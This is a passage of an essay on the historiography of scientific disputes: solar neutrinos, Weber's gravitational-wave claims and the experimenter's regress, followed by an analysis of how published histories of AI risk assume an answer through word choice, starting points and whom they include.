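The Sun shines because hydrogen nuclei in its core fuse into helium. The same reactions give off neutrinos, particles that interact so rarely with matter that nearly all pass through the Earth. Raymond Davis, a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, worked out how to detect a few. A neutrino that strikes an atom of chlorine-37 can turn it into radioactive argon-37, which a chemist can flush out and count as it decays. In the mid-1960s Davis filled a tank about a mile down a South Dakota mine with 100,000 gallons of dry-cleaning fluid, which is rich in chlorine.

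The astrophysicist John Bahcall calculated that about 54 billion neutrinos would cross each square centimetre of the Earth's surface every second, and that between 4 and 10 a day would react with chlorine in Davis's tank, according to the textbook chapter *The Politics of Testing in Modern, "Big" Science* (Schuster, 2020).

Davis found far fewer, and the gap remained after Bahcall lowered the prediction. Physics Today's *Solar‐neutrino hunters still seek explanation* (1978) gives an eight-year average of 1.7 ± 0.4 solar neutrino units, against a prediction of 4.7. One unit is 10⁻³⁶ captures per target atom per second. The tank held roughly 2 × 10³⁰ atoms of chlorine-37, so Davis should have found nearly one new argon atom a day, but he was finding about one every three days. The final figure in his Nobel lecture, Davis (2003), was 2.56 units. By then the predictions had risen too, and about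 two-thirds of the expected neutrinos were still missing.

The prediction depended on assumptions about the structure of the Sun, the rates of nuclear reactions, the behaviour of neutrinos on their way to Earth and the chemistry of argon in the tank. A mistake in any of them could have produced the deficit, and physicists suggested dozens of possible mistakes.

### How Pinch studied the dispute

Pinch described the search for the mistake in *Confronting Nature* (1986), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, *The development of solar-neutrino astronomy* (1982). The thesis covers 1958 to 1978 and draws on interviews, letters and scientific papers. Pinch treated findings "as if they are not constrained in any way by the natural world", the strict version of Collins's methodological relativism. To show that an accepted result was open to challenge, he looked for someone who had challenged it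 and set out how reasonable the challenge was.

For Davis's measurement, that person was Jacobs, a scientist who argued in the mid-1970s that some of the argon might be staying in the tank. Davis had already put known amounts of argon into the fluid and recovered them. Jacobs objected that Davis had added neutral atoms, while a neutrino leaves behind an electrically charged one, which might behave differently. A further test used chlorine-36, which decays into argon while still part of the fluid's molecules. This test convinced most scientists, but Pinch worked out how a "hypothetical Jacobs" could have rejected it too.

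In *Experimental Questions* (1993), Allan Franklin, a physicist who also writes about the history and philosophy of experiments, drew a different lesson from the same episode. He concluded that a determined critic can hold out, but only by appearing more and more unreasonable. The two lessons are compatible, because Pinch asked whether an objection was still possible and Franklin asked whether it was still sensible. Franklin's question matters more to a historian who wants to judge reasoning, and it could be answered before the missing neutrinos were explained. Anyone could check how far the chlorine-36 test had met Jacobs's objection.

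The challenger to the solar model in Pinch's study was Carl Rouse, a physicist who had worked at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. Specialists had no good theory of the churning gas in the Sun's outer layers, so they routinely adjusted one number in their models until the computed Sun was the right size. Rouse considered this a fudge. In 1963 he tried to get the Sun's brightness and size right without the adjustment, and he needed a hotter, less dense core with more helium. *The Astrophysical Journal* rejected his paper after a referee called the approach "highly unorthodox". When Pinch asked several specialists about Rouse in 1978, some admitted that they had not looked at his work for years. Pinch concluded that there was no compelling reason to find Rouse's approach less plausible than the standard one.

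### The answer from Sudbury

Neutrinos come in three types: electron, muon and tau. The Sun produces only the electron type, and according to a National Academies Press report, chlorine detectors register only that type. Davis would therefore have missed any neutrinos that changed type on the way to Earth. Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo suggested such a change in 1969, but it required neutrinos to have mass, and physicists generally assumed that they had none.

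The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, two kilometres underground in Ontario, could test the idea because it used 1,000 tonnes of heavy water. One reaction in heavy water responds only to electron neutrinos, and another responds equally to all three types. If neutrinos did not change type, both reactions would give the same total. The observatory's first results, in 2001, pointed to a change. The decisive comparison came a year later in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*, by Ahmad, Allen and colleagues. In the energy range the observatory could detect, they found about 1.8 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second, and about 5.1 million neutrinos of all types. *Review of Solar Neutrino Experiments* puts the evidence for a change of type at 5.3 standard deviations, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference less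 than once in a million tries.

McDonald reported in *Sudbury Neutrino Observatory Results* that the total also agreed well with the solar model. Soper's page for astronomy students, *Conclusion about neutrinos from the sun* (2007), concludes that the chlorine experiment and the solar model were right and the standard picture of neutrinos was wrong.

Davis's measurement conflicted with Bahcall's prediction for three decades, and both turned out to be sound. A historian in 1986 who chose between the experiment and the model would have been wrong either way. Even the theorists conceded too much when, as Pinch records, Bahcall and his senior colleague William Fowler publicly acknowledged in 1972 that the Sun was not understood.

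### What survives of Pinch's account

Rouse had argued since 1963 that physicists did not really understand the Sun, and Pinch's thesis considered it beyond doubt that Davis's measurement had confirmed this. That claim turned out to be wrong, because the neutrinos had gone missing after they left the Sun's core. Pinch had even noticed that Rouse's model implied more neutrinos than the standard one, which would have made the deficit larger.

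In this sentence Pinch judges the outcome, which his method should have kept him from doing. His list of proposed explanations included Gribov and Pontecorvo's paper, and he wrote elsewhere in the thesis that nobody yet knew what the explanation would be. He could have written that Rouse took Davis's result as a vindication, which was true in 1982 and still is.

Pinch's explanation of how Davis got an unwelcome result accepted has lasted much better. Even though the measurement was correct, its acceptance needs explaining, because nobody had repeated the experiment and, by Pinch's account, the theorists were not finally convinced until 1978. He traced their patience to a partnership that began twenty years earlier, when astrophysicists at Caltech helped Davis win funding because they wanted a test of their theory. Davis mailed them all his data and ran tests that he thought were largely a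 waste of time. He also avoided strong opinions about solar models, and they kept most of their doubts about his experiment out of print. Sanford Lab, which now occupies the mine, also describes Bahcall and Davis as close collaborators and friends.

Pinch called Davis's tests an example of "ritualised rationality", which understates their value. If the argon had stayed in the tank, the tests could have shown it, and Davis would have had to withdraw his result. The tests may have reassured his partners as a ritual does, but they were also evidence, and Pinch could have acknowledged that in 1982 without knowing what had happened to the missing neutrinos.

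Schuster's chapter, which relies on Pinch's book, fared worse. It went online in 2020 but reads as though Schuster wrote it before the Sudbury results, since it tells students that no consensus has been reached "to the present day". Schuster thought scientists would most likely close the gap by changing the theory of the Sun's structure or the chemistry of the detector, and "probably not fundamental physics". This was a reasonable guess, since scientists tend to give up minor assumptions before major ones, but the mistake was in fundamental physics.

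### Weber's bars and the experimenter's regress

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent events in space, such as two stars colliding, send out ripples that very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the late 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected these gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, which a passing wave should set ringing. To rule out local disturbances such as traffic, he counted only pulses that appeared in two widely separated bars at once. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, reports that Weber found about a thousand times more pulses than physicists expected from the theory. Six other experiments found none. By 1975 almost every physicist had rejected the claim, though Weber defended it until his death in 2000.

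Collins arrived at the height of the dispute. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he recalls interviewing eight scientists in Britain and America in 1972 and a further 14 later. He noticed that they could not agree on which experiments were any good, and he eventually called their difficulty the experimenter's regress. It runs as follows:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look.
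2. Building a detector takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the surest sign of a good one is that it gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is to detect waves if they are there and nothing if they are not.
4. Physicists do not know which result is correct until they have found out whether the waves are there, which returns them to the first step.

Weber and his critics had no agreed source of gravitational waves to test their detectors against, as a cook can test a thermometer in water because everyone agrees on its boiling point. If another laboratory saw nothing, Weber could say that its detector was poor, and the laboratory could answer that his pulses were noise. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), Collins argues that negative results alone did not defeat Weber's claim, and that certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which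 experiments counted as competent.

### Franklin's objection

Franklin thinks the evidence was enough. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Neither Weber nor his critics could find such pulses with his method of analysis. The critics also exchanged data and computer programs, and looked for his effect with his preferred method as well as their own.

In his reply, Collins concentrated on the artificial pulses. Testing a detector with them assumes that they affect the bar as a gravitational wave would, and this was part of the dispute. A Cardiff University page on Collins's research suggests that Weber could have supported his case for longer by refusing to accept one such calibration. Weber did try something similar when he conceded that his critics' method was better at finding short pulses and inferred that the real waves came in longer ones. The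 physicist Ronald Drever had looked for longer pulses and found nothing.

Other checks did not depend on what a gravitational wave looks like. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false matches between his two detectors. He also reported matches between his data and another group's, but the two sets had been recorded four hours apart. A gravitational wave crosses the Earth in a small fraction of a second, so his method of finding matches was faulty. He had at first reported that his pulses peaked every 24 hours, when the detectors were best placed to pick up waves from the centre of the galaxy. But the Earth does not block gravitational waves, so the peak should have come every 12 hours. The pattern later disappeared.

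These mistakes break the regress at its second step, because a physicist in 1975 could see that Weber's analysis was unreliable without knowing whether any waves were reaching the Earth. Franklin is right that the rejection was well founded, even if Collins is also right that no single failed replication compelled it.

Collins's account better explains what happened next. In 1976 Weber published new data and answered the charge that he had chosen his threshold for counting a pulse to get the result he wanted. Nobody tried to refute this defence. Franklin found only seven citations of Weber's 1976 and 1977 papers on gravitational waves over the next few years, and concludes that Weber had lost all credibility on the subject. Physicists may have been sensible to spend their time elsewhere, but they had not examined Weber's defence, so they could not have been responding to flaws in it.

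### The detection of 2015

Detecting the waves took much longer than physicists had hoped. In *Shadowed by a sociologist* (2005), a Physics World review of Collins's earlier history, a reviewer who had joined the search in 1973 expecting to need a couple of years wrote that discovery "has always been a few years away". The detection came on 14 September 2015. By then physicists had replaced the bars with LIGO, a pair of American detectors that send laser light along arms four kilometres long and register changes in length of about a ten-thousandth of a proton's width. Allen's *Gravity’s Kiss* (2017), a review of Collins's book of the same name, explains that the waves came from two black holes that had spiralled together and merged. The collaboration announced the detection in February 2016.

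LIGO's detection proved Weber right that gravitational waves reach the Earth, but not that he had found any. The waves it recorded were far too weak for his bars to detect. A historian who wrote in 1980 that physicists had rejected Weber's claim would have nothing to correct. It would have been a mistake to add that Weber had shown gravitational waves to be undetectable, because his failure to detect them did not refute the prediction that they exist.

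Collins had been following the search for more than forty years, and the collaboration gave him access to its emails and conference calls. *Gravity's Kiss*, another review of the book, by Foust, places him somewhere between an active participant and an outside historian. Collins first heard of the signal on a Monday evening and assumed it was another false alarm. By Thursday morning he had decided it was "the real thing" and started to write.

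He saw that this phrase was awkward for someone who had spent decades refusing to explain scientists' beliefs by saying they were true, so he separated two roles. He shared the physicists' excitement and belief as an honorary member of their community, but as a sociologist he kept to methodological relativism and still had to explain why this claim persuaded people when about half a dozen others since Weber's had failed. By 1981 he had already given up the more ambitious idea that case studies could prove the physical world to be a social construct.

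He thought later experimenters were in a different position. Now that physicists agree that detectable gravitational waves exist, they can judge a new detector partly by whether it finds them. The regress therefore applies only while a question is open.

*Changing Order* (1985), the book that named the regress, describes the physicists' predicament in the early 1970s, and that description still stands. Collins wrote that the correct outcome "depends upon whether there are gravity waves hitting the Earth in detectable fluxes" (excerpted on a University of Pittsburgh page). The physicists did not yet know whether there were, and the later discovery of waves does not make that any less of a problem for them at the time.

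The bolder claim that people can recognise working apparatus only by its ability to produce the proper outcome looks much weaker. The same passage adds that "Other indicators cannot be found," but the physicists who accepted the 2015 signal had to rely on other indicators, because no detector had ever produced an agreed detection. Two instruments about 3,000 kilometres apart had recorded the same pattern within a hundredth of a second. The collaboration had also rehearsed at least twice, when organisers secretly added a fake signal to the data to see whether the analysts would find it and how they would argue about it.

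Collins could reply that the physicists did know roughly what the proper outcome was. Most already believed in gravitational waves, and they had calculated the pattern that merging black holes should produce. He had also watched the rehearsals and found that the physicists could never settle the matter from the data without some agreement about how to interpret them. This reply fairly defends the claim that judgment is always needed, but the passage denied that there was anything else to judge by.

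### Choosing a precedent

People who write about AI risk often compare it with an earlier scientific dispute, and their choice of dispute can decide their conclusion. A comparison with continental drift suggests that those who warn about AI will one day be vindicated by their profession, as Wegener was, while a comparison with cold fusion suggests that the excitement will fade and leave a small group of believers. Either comparison may show a real similarity, such as how a profession treats outsiders, but a writer who picks a case because of how it ended has assumed a verdict on AI.

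A writer who considers only vindication and debunking will miss two other possible endings, which the cases in this section suggest. If AI risk resembled the solar neutrino problem, the arguments for alarm and for calm might both prove largely sound, with the mistake in an assumption that both sides shared. If it resembled Weber's case, the danger might be real despite a fault in some famous experiment that seemed to demonstrate it. That these endings happened in physics does not make either more likely for AI risk.

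Adding more cases does not solve the problem if writers choose them because they are interesting. *The Golem*, by Collins and Pinch, covers cold fusion, Weber's gravitational waves and solar neutrinos, along with disputes about relativity, the origin of life and the sex life of lizards. These varied cases illustrate well how scientists argue, but they can't be used to estimate how often rejected claims turn out to be true.

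Rejected claims that prove correct are more likely to become famous, so readers overestimate how common they are. Suppose that scientists reject 100 claims and 5 later prove correct. Writers celebrate all 5, and also retell 5 of the failures because they were scandalous. Readers then know ten stories, and in half of them the rejected claim was correct, although the true rate was one in twenty. Pinch saw part of this problem in 1982. After explaining how Davis won acceptance for an unexpected result, he wrote that researchers also needed to study experimenters who had failed to win it.

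To select cases more fairly, researchers would write down a rule before looking at how any dispute ended. For AI risk, the rule might include every public warning by qualified people that a technology then under development could cause harm on an unprecedented scale. Researchers would look for these warnings in the newspapers, journals and official hearings of the time, since later histories leave out most of the warnings that came to nothing. They could also ask people to read descriptions of the disputes, with the endings removed, and judge how closely each resembled the dispute over AI. This would not work for famous cases, because readers would already know the endings, which is another reason to include obscure ones.

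Such a rule would exclude continental drift, cold fusion, solar neutrinos and gravitational waves. These were disputes about nature, and the continents moved at the same speed whatever geologists believed. A warning about a technology, however, can change what people build. Before 2000, for example, programmers spent years repairing software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January, and people still disagree about how much the repairs prevented. A fair count would have to include cases like this and mark their outcomes as uncertain, because leaving them out would exclude warnings that people acted on.

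The rule would also have to specify the point at which to compare disputes. Continental drift looked like a losing idea in the 1930s and a winning one in 1966, so a writer can make it resemble almost any present controversy by choosing the year. Nobody knows whether the AI dispute of 2026 is near its beginning or its end, so researchers can't match it to past disputes by stage. They could instead compare the evidence in each dispute at a fixed interval, say ten years, after the first warning to attract wide attention.

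## How published histories of AI risk assume an answer

A historian who chooses no precedent can still take a side on AI with an ordinary verb. The statistician I. J. Good published a paper in 1965 about machines cleverer than people, and a historian could write that "he foresaw the danger" or that "he started a panic." Each description assumes an answer to the central question. Published histories of AI risk contain many such phrases, and their choices of where to begin, whom to include and where to stop can also assume an answer.

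### The Ideal Chronicler

Nobody can write one of Danto's narrative sentences, which describe an event by reference to a later one, until the later event has happened. To show why, Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything as it happens, even in people's minds, and immediately writes it all down. In May 1618 the Chronicler would record how Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors out of a castle window, and what each man was thinking. But the Chronicler could not write "the Thirty Years War began in 1618", because nobody knew then how long the war would last. *What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophical paper, repeats another of Danto's examples, in which the Chronicler records Isaac Newton's birth as just another birth.

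As van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), both the earlier and the later event must have happened before a narrative sentence can be true. Nobody can truly say that a gardener planted a prize-winning rose until the rose has won a prize. The same applies to forecasts. If someone predicts that a new book will become a classic, a historian can report the prediction at once, but can't write that it was correct until the book is a classic.

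*What did Danto show?* accepts Danto's point about the Chronicler but argues that its practical importance is negligible, because everyone already knows that claims about an undecided future have to wait. It adds that history is not special in this respect, since biologists cannot tell that a split in a population has started a new species until many generations later. Both points are fair, but historians who know the rule can still break it. Few would write "AI will kill us" in a history. They are much more likely to write that someone "foresaw" the danger, without noticing that this is also a forecast.

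### Four phrases that need an outcome

| Phrase | What it assumes | What a historian can write now |
|---|---|---|
| "Foresaw the danger" | The danger is real | "Predicted a catastrophe", with the date and any odds given |
| "Ignored the warning" | There was something to heed | "Read the paper and did not change their plans" |
| "Moral panic" | The fear was greater than the danger | "Fear spread quickly", with evidence of how far |
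| "Distraction" | Something else mattered more | "Newspapers wrote more about extinction and less about bias", if they did |

"Foresaw" is the strictest of these, because nobody can foresee a danger that does not exist. "Warning" is looser, since a warning can be false, but a writer who says that a company ignored a warning usually means that it should have listened.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a study of how British newspapers, courts and police reacted to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside resorts. The term implies that a reaction was out of proportion. Cohen could compare the headlines with the damage, which was minor. A historian of AI risk can count the headlines but has no agreed measure of the danger to compare them with.

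"Distraction" is more complicated. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes, without endorsing or rejecting it, a "Distraction Argument" that focusing on unlikely but enormous risks takes talent, money and attention away from harms that AI already does, especially to marginalised people. The argument combines two claims, that attention moved and that it should have stayed where it was.

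Anyone can investigate the first claim now. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, and found that the share about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share about AI ethics. This does not show that safety grew at the expense of ethics. The conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of papers on both subjects could have grown. The result also depends on how the two subjects are defined. Roytburg and Miller defined them differently and counted 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics over roughly the same years. To find out whether one subject grew at the other's expense, a historian would have to follow grants and individual careers.

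The second claim usually depends on how great the danger is. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Tegmark took the danger seriously enough to put it first, while many of his critics think it is remote. A critic could also argue that present harms deserve priority even if the danger is real, because they are certain and fall on people who have already suffered. That argument depends on values rather than on whether the danger proves real. A historian who calls AI safety a distraction for that reason should say so.

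### One paper told in three ways

Most accounts of AI risk quote the same few lines of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In those lines, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, which would cause an "intelligence explosion". The three short accounts below describe this paper accurately, except for the words that assume an answer.

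The first assumes that the danger is real:

> I. J. Good broke German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where he saw machines help to win a war, and he worked on some of the first computers. In 1965 he foresaw a far greater danger. A machine cleverer than people would design even cleverer machines and leave human intelligence far behind. People would be safe only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His profession ignored the warning. As late as 2009, the year Good died, a panel of AI researchers was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Good had grasped the full truth by 1998, when he wrote that people were lemmings and that international competition would keep them from stopping the machines.

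The second assumes that it is not:

> In the early 1960s, when computer scientists were promising to build thinking machines, the statistician I. J. Good gave the fantasy a scholarly air by declaring that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" soon. He thought such a machine would be worth far more to the world than the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom someone had valued at 100,000 million pounds. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, a film in which a computer murders astronauts. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used Good's speculation to announce the end of the human era, and a panic began. Good had expected his machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody had built one by then.

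The third leaves the question open:

I. J. Good opened a 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Much of the paper was about how the brain works, because he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion", and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought one would probably exist by 2000, but none had been built by then. In 1959 he had written that such an explosion might lead to utopia or to human extermination, and by 1998 he suspected extinction. Vinge took up the argument in 1993, and a panel of AI researchers doubted it in 2009. In 2026 researchers still disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.

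| | Danger real | Danger not real | Question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it includes | The code-breaking, the condition about control, Good's fears in 1998 | The opening claim, the comparison with Keynes, the film, the missed date | The opening claim, the condition, the missed date, Good's views in 1959 and 1998 |
| Whom it names besides Good | Turing | Keynes, Kubrick, Vinge | Vinge |
| Where it stops | Good's death in 2009 | The end of the century | The disagreement of 2026 |

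More neutral words would not make the first two accounts fair. If "foresaw" became "predicted", the first would still omit that Good wanted people to build the machine and got the date wrong. The second would still leave out his condition about control and his later fears, even with "concern" in place of "panic". Historians can test a draft by asking which facts they would have chosen if they had expected the opposite answer.

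No account of this length can include everything, and a writer's other interests also guide what goes in. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a critical blog post, picks out a line in which Good thanks Euthie Anthony of IDA for typing the paper. IDA was the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the American military. A historian of military research might start there, whatever they thought about extinction.

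People have published accounts much like the first two. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, tells the first in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter of his book *Our Final Invention* (2013). He travelled to Virginia to interview Good's friends, and Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him the unpublished 1998 note. Barrat also noticed that writers almost always leave out the 1965 paper's opening sentence about survival and its condition about control. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the famous passage just before the condition.

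Barrat calls the 1998 note "a footnote that turned everything around". The note shows only that Good had become more pessimistic, and his pessimism is not evidence about what machines will do. The change was also smaller than Barrat suggests. Barrat dates the idea to Good's talks of 1962, but *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline written from within the field, dates it to 1959, when Good had already named extermination as a possible result.

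The second story appears on an anonymous website called Boys Who Cried AI. It lists Good's forecast as closed and incorrect because no ultraintelligent machine existed by the end of the twentieth century. That is correct about the date, but the site's name implies much more by comparing Good to the boy who cried wolf. The comparison suits a sceptic poorly, because the wolf does come at the end of the fable.

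Reference works can also assume an answer. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the concept "later known as" the technological singularity. This narrative sentence is sound because the name did catch on. But the entry adds that the concept "anticipates the eventual existence of superhuman intelligence", which treats a prediction as though it had already come true.

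### Where longer histories begin

Longer histories of AI risk come from supporters of the field, from its opponents, and from writers who try to be neither. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) write as participants in the field. "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024) is by two critics, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they criticise. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) and *X-Risk* (2020), by Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cover the whole idea that humanity could die out. Ballatore and Natale, who study digital media and culture, wrote *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (2023). The journalist Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical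 history of OpenAI.

| Account | Where it begins | Main cast | How it explains beliefs | Telling phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moynihan | Beliefs before the Enlightenment | Philosophers, naturalists, poets | Changes in science and in ideas about value | "Discovered its own extinction" |
| Torres | Ancient Greece | Scientists, philosophers, theologians | Decline of religious belief, new scientific findings | "Existential moods" |
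| Burden and colleagues | Turing in 1950, after a nod to *Frankenstein* | AI safety researchers and their internal critics | Arguments, technical progress, publicity, money | "Maturing from pure speculation" |
| Gebru and Torres | The eugenics movement | Transhumanists, longtermists, AI companies | Inherited ideology, funding | "The promise of utopia" |
| Ballatore and Natale | AI research in the 1940s and 1950s | AI researchers, their critics, journalists | The way controversy keeps an idea in public view | "Myth of the thinking machine" |
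| Hao | The founding of OpenAI in 2015 | Executives, staff, data workers, local activists | Ambition, ideology, money | "Dreams and nightmares" |

Moynihan and Torres start centuries before computers, so most of their material concerns questions that have since been settled. Species do die out, large asteroids have struck the Earth, and nuclear weapons exist. Moynihan writes in the subtitle that humanity "discovered" its own extinction, a verb that is justified for the general possibility but not yet for extinction by AI. Readers who have followed a series of genuine discoveries may assume that extinction by AI is another. Torres avoids this problem by dividing Western history into five "existential moods", according to how people felt about the survival of humanity, because people can be in a mood whether or not there is anything to fear. Both books are valuable for showing that the belief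 in human extinction has a history. For most of the past, people who imagined the end of the world expected God to bring it about and something to follow.

Histories that begin later must choose the field's predecessors, and the choice affects how respectable the field looks. Burden and colleagues begin with Turing, one of the most admired figures in computing. Gebru and Torres begin with eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. According to Silva's summary, they trace the AI safety movement to a "second wave" of eugenics through overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roytburg and Miller go back no further than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

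Both long lines of descent may be partly correct, since a movement can have many sources. Neither shows whether AI is dangerous, because a respected founder can be wrong and people with ugly ideas can notice a real hazard. Historians can, however, check whether each link exists. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, so Good certainly influenced him. A resemblance between two ideas, or the fact that one came before the other, is much weaker evidence of influence.

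Writers quote Turing for different purposes. Muehlhauser quotes his 1951 prediction that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a public lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing imagined people turning off the power and still feeling "greatly humbled", and then turns to science fiction. Readers of the first quotation will think of Turing as an early theorist of takeover, while readers of the second may conclude that he worried mostly about human pride.

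Burden and colleagues also describe work from before 2000 as thinking about "the alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. Turing and Good did not use that term. *What did Danto show?* discusses cases like this alongside Danto's own. In 1831 Charles Darwin searched a Welsh valley for fossils and failed to notice that ice had scratched the rocks and carried the boulders there, because he did not yet know to look for traces of glaciers. A historian may properly say that Darwin was looking at glacial evidence, and may also say that Good touched on alignment, which will be true however the central question is answered. But describing Good this way makes him look like an early member of a field that did not exist, when he was mainly trying to explain how to build the machine.

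### Whom they include

Burden and colleagues divide their history into three periods: early speculation, formal work from 2000, and a modern period that begins after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). They include facts that are awkward for their own side. Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build advanced AI for the good it could do, and it turned to the dangers only later. Burden and colleagues admit that they do not know exactly when. They also record that the astronomer Martin Rees, an editor of the book in which their chapter appears, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". They call his scepticism "perfectly reasonable" given how speculative the ideas then were.

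Most of the critics in the chapter want to improve the case for worry. Those who think the whole subject mistaken or harmful hardly appear. Burden and colleagues call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper that Gebru co-wrote about the harms of such models. They use it to make the technical point that the models only continue a text in a likely way, and they leave out the dispute over the paper. Silva treats the same paper as part of a conflict, noting that it led to Gebru's departure from Google and that Geoffrey Hinton, when a journalist asked about the risks it described, replied that the possibility of AI replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. A reader of only one account would not learn what the paper meant to the other side.

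Hao includes people whom most histories of AI risk leave out, such as the workers in Kenya who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI and the activists in Chile who opposed a data centre's use of water. Their experience affected the dispute, because critics of the companies ask why imagined victims should come before actual ones, but it does not bear on whether AI could cause human extinction. Hao also describes the people inside OpenAI who feared AI and those who wanted to speed it up in much the same terms. The American subtitle's "dreams and nightmares" treats the two groups alike, but it favours the view that the danger is unreal, because nightmares are imaginary.

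Roytburg and Miller mapped who had written papers with whom and found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, either safety or ethics. A history of selected individuals could not show this pattern, and the finding doesn't depend on any view about the risk of catastrophe. But they call the division a "schism" and say that research has "diverged", which suggests the camps were once united. Their own summary traces the camps to separate origins, one in philosophical work on existential risk and the other in critical theory and the social study of science. A historian could instead say that the two groups developed separately and seldom worked together.

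### How they explain what people believe

Burden and colleagues attribute concern about AI mainly to the arguments for it. They reduce the case up to 2014 to three steps: AI progress will suddenly produce a system able to dominate the world, almost any goal would lead such a system to cause a catastrophe, and so building one without great care will end in disaster. They then describe objections, including Paul Christiano's argument that progress may not be sudden because slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first. Ben Garfinkel questioned the second step with an example about aeroplanes. Most possible arrangements of a plane's windows leave at least one open, but we can't conclude that real planes have open windows, because designers have strong reasons to close them all. Similarly, even if most possible AI systems would seek power, the ones people choose to build might not.

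This is the best part of the chapter, and it would be useful to a reader on either side. The chapter concludes that each challenged assumption is either unnecessary or still plausible, and it describes the scrutiny as welcome because it left the case in a better position. That could be right. But "maturing" suggests that the field is approaching the truth about a real problem, and a field can acquire institutes, funding and careful internal debate without doing so. Phrenology, for example, had societies and a journal.

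In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) openly explains only one side of the debate. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, sets out to find the "root causes" of scepticism and suggest ways to reduce it. The sceptics he describes are people without training in AI safety, AI researchers with the wrong expertise, professional doubters, people who have not read the literature or have seen only weak versions of the arguments, and people whose income depends on AI. He compares them with tobacco companies and climate change deniers. He also calls sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings", and he uses the word denial mainly for those who dismiss the risks of existing systems, since the evidence about future ones "is not as strong".

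Yampolskiy's account is asymmetric because it treats only disbelief as needing a causal explanation. It relies on a "scientific consensus" that sceptics reject, but much of this is the consensus of the AI safety community. He does not count most AI researchers as experts on the question, so their doubts cannot weaken that consensus. He also lists "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among the biased objections. He has a point that someone who builds AI systems need not know much about their safety, just as an expert on cement need not know where to put emergency exits. But many safety specialists entered the field because they were worried, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence.

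Every cause on Yampolskiy's list could also apply to people who worry about AI risk. Some have no technical training, some have read only one side, and some earn their living by researching the danger. A historian could therefore use the list as questions to ask about everyone. The paper is also useful as a record of the dispute. Yampolskiy sorts about 35 objections into six groups and collects the insults that safety researchers had received, including "AI weenies" and "technopanic".

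Gebru and Torres take nearly the opposite approach to his, explaining belief in the danger more by its ancestry than by its arguments. Silva, who follows them, writes that the neglect of racism in AI safety is "not an accident" but a feature of the field's intellectual roots. This approach shows how much the people who hope for superintelligence and the people who fear it have in common, including friends, funders and a belief that it is coming. Burden and colleagues barely mention this. The approach works less well for individuals. Someone who joined the field in 2023 after using a chatbot may never have heard of the earlier movements, so a historian would need evidence of influence in each case. The science writer Adam Becker goes further in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which argues that the hopes and fears about superintelligence have little basis in science, and whose subtitle calls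 the movement a "crusade". He at least makes the scientific argument before explaining why people hold these beliefs.

Ballatore and Natale ask why the idea of a thinking machine has survived so many disappointments. They answer that the quarrel between enthusiasts and critics keeps it alive, which could be true whether or not anyone ever builds such a machine. They point out that magazines such as *New Scientist* printed critical articles beside enthusiastic ones even in the optimistic 1960s, whereas the usual story has AI passing through "summers" of optimism and "winters" of neglect. They compare AI with parapsychology, another field that controversy has sustained, though they note that parapsychology's results are far less impressive.

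They define a technological myth as a belief that becomes pervasive, whether true or false. Most readers will still take "myth" to mean "falsehood", so defining the word near the beginning is not enough.

### Where they stop

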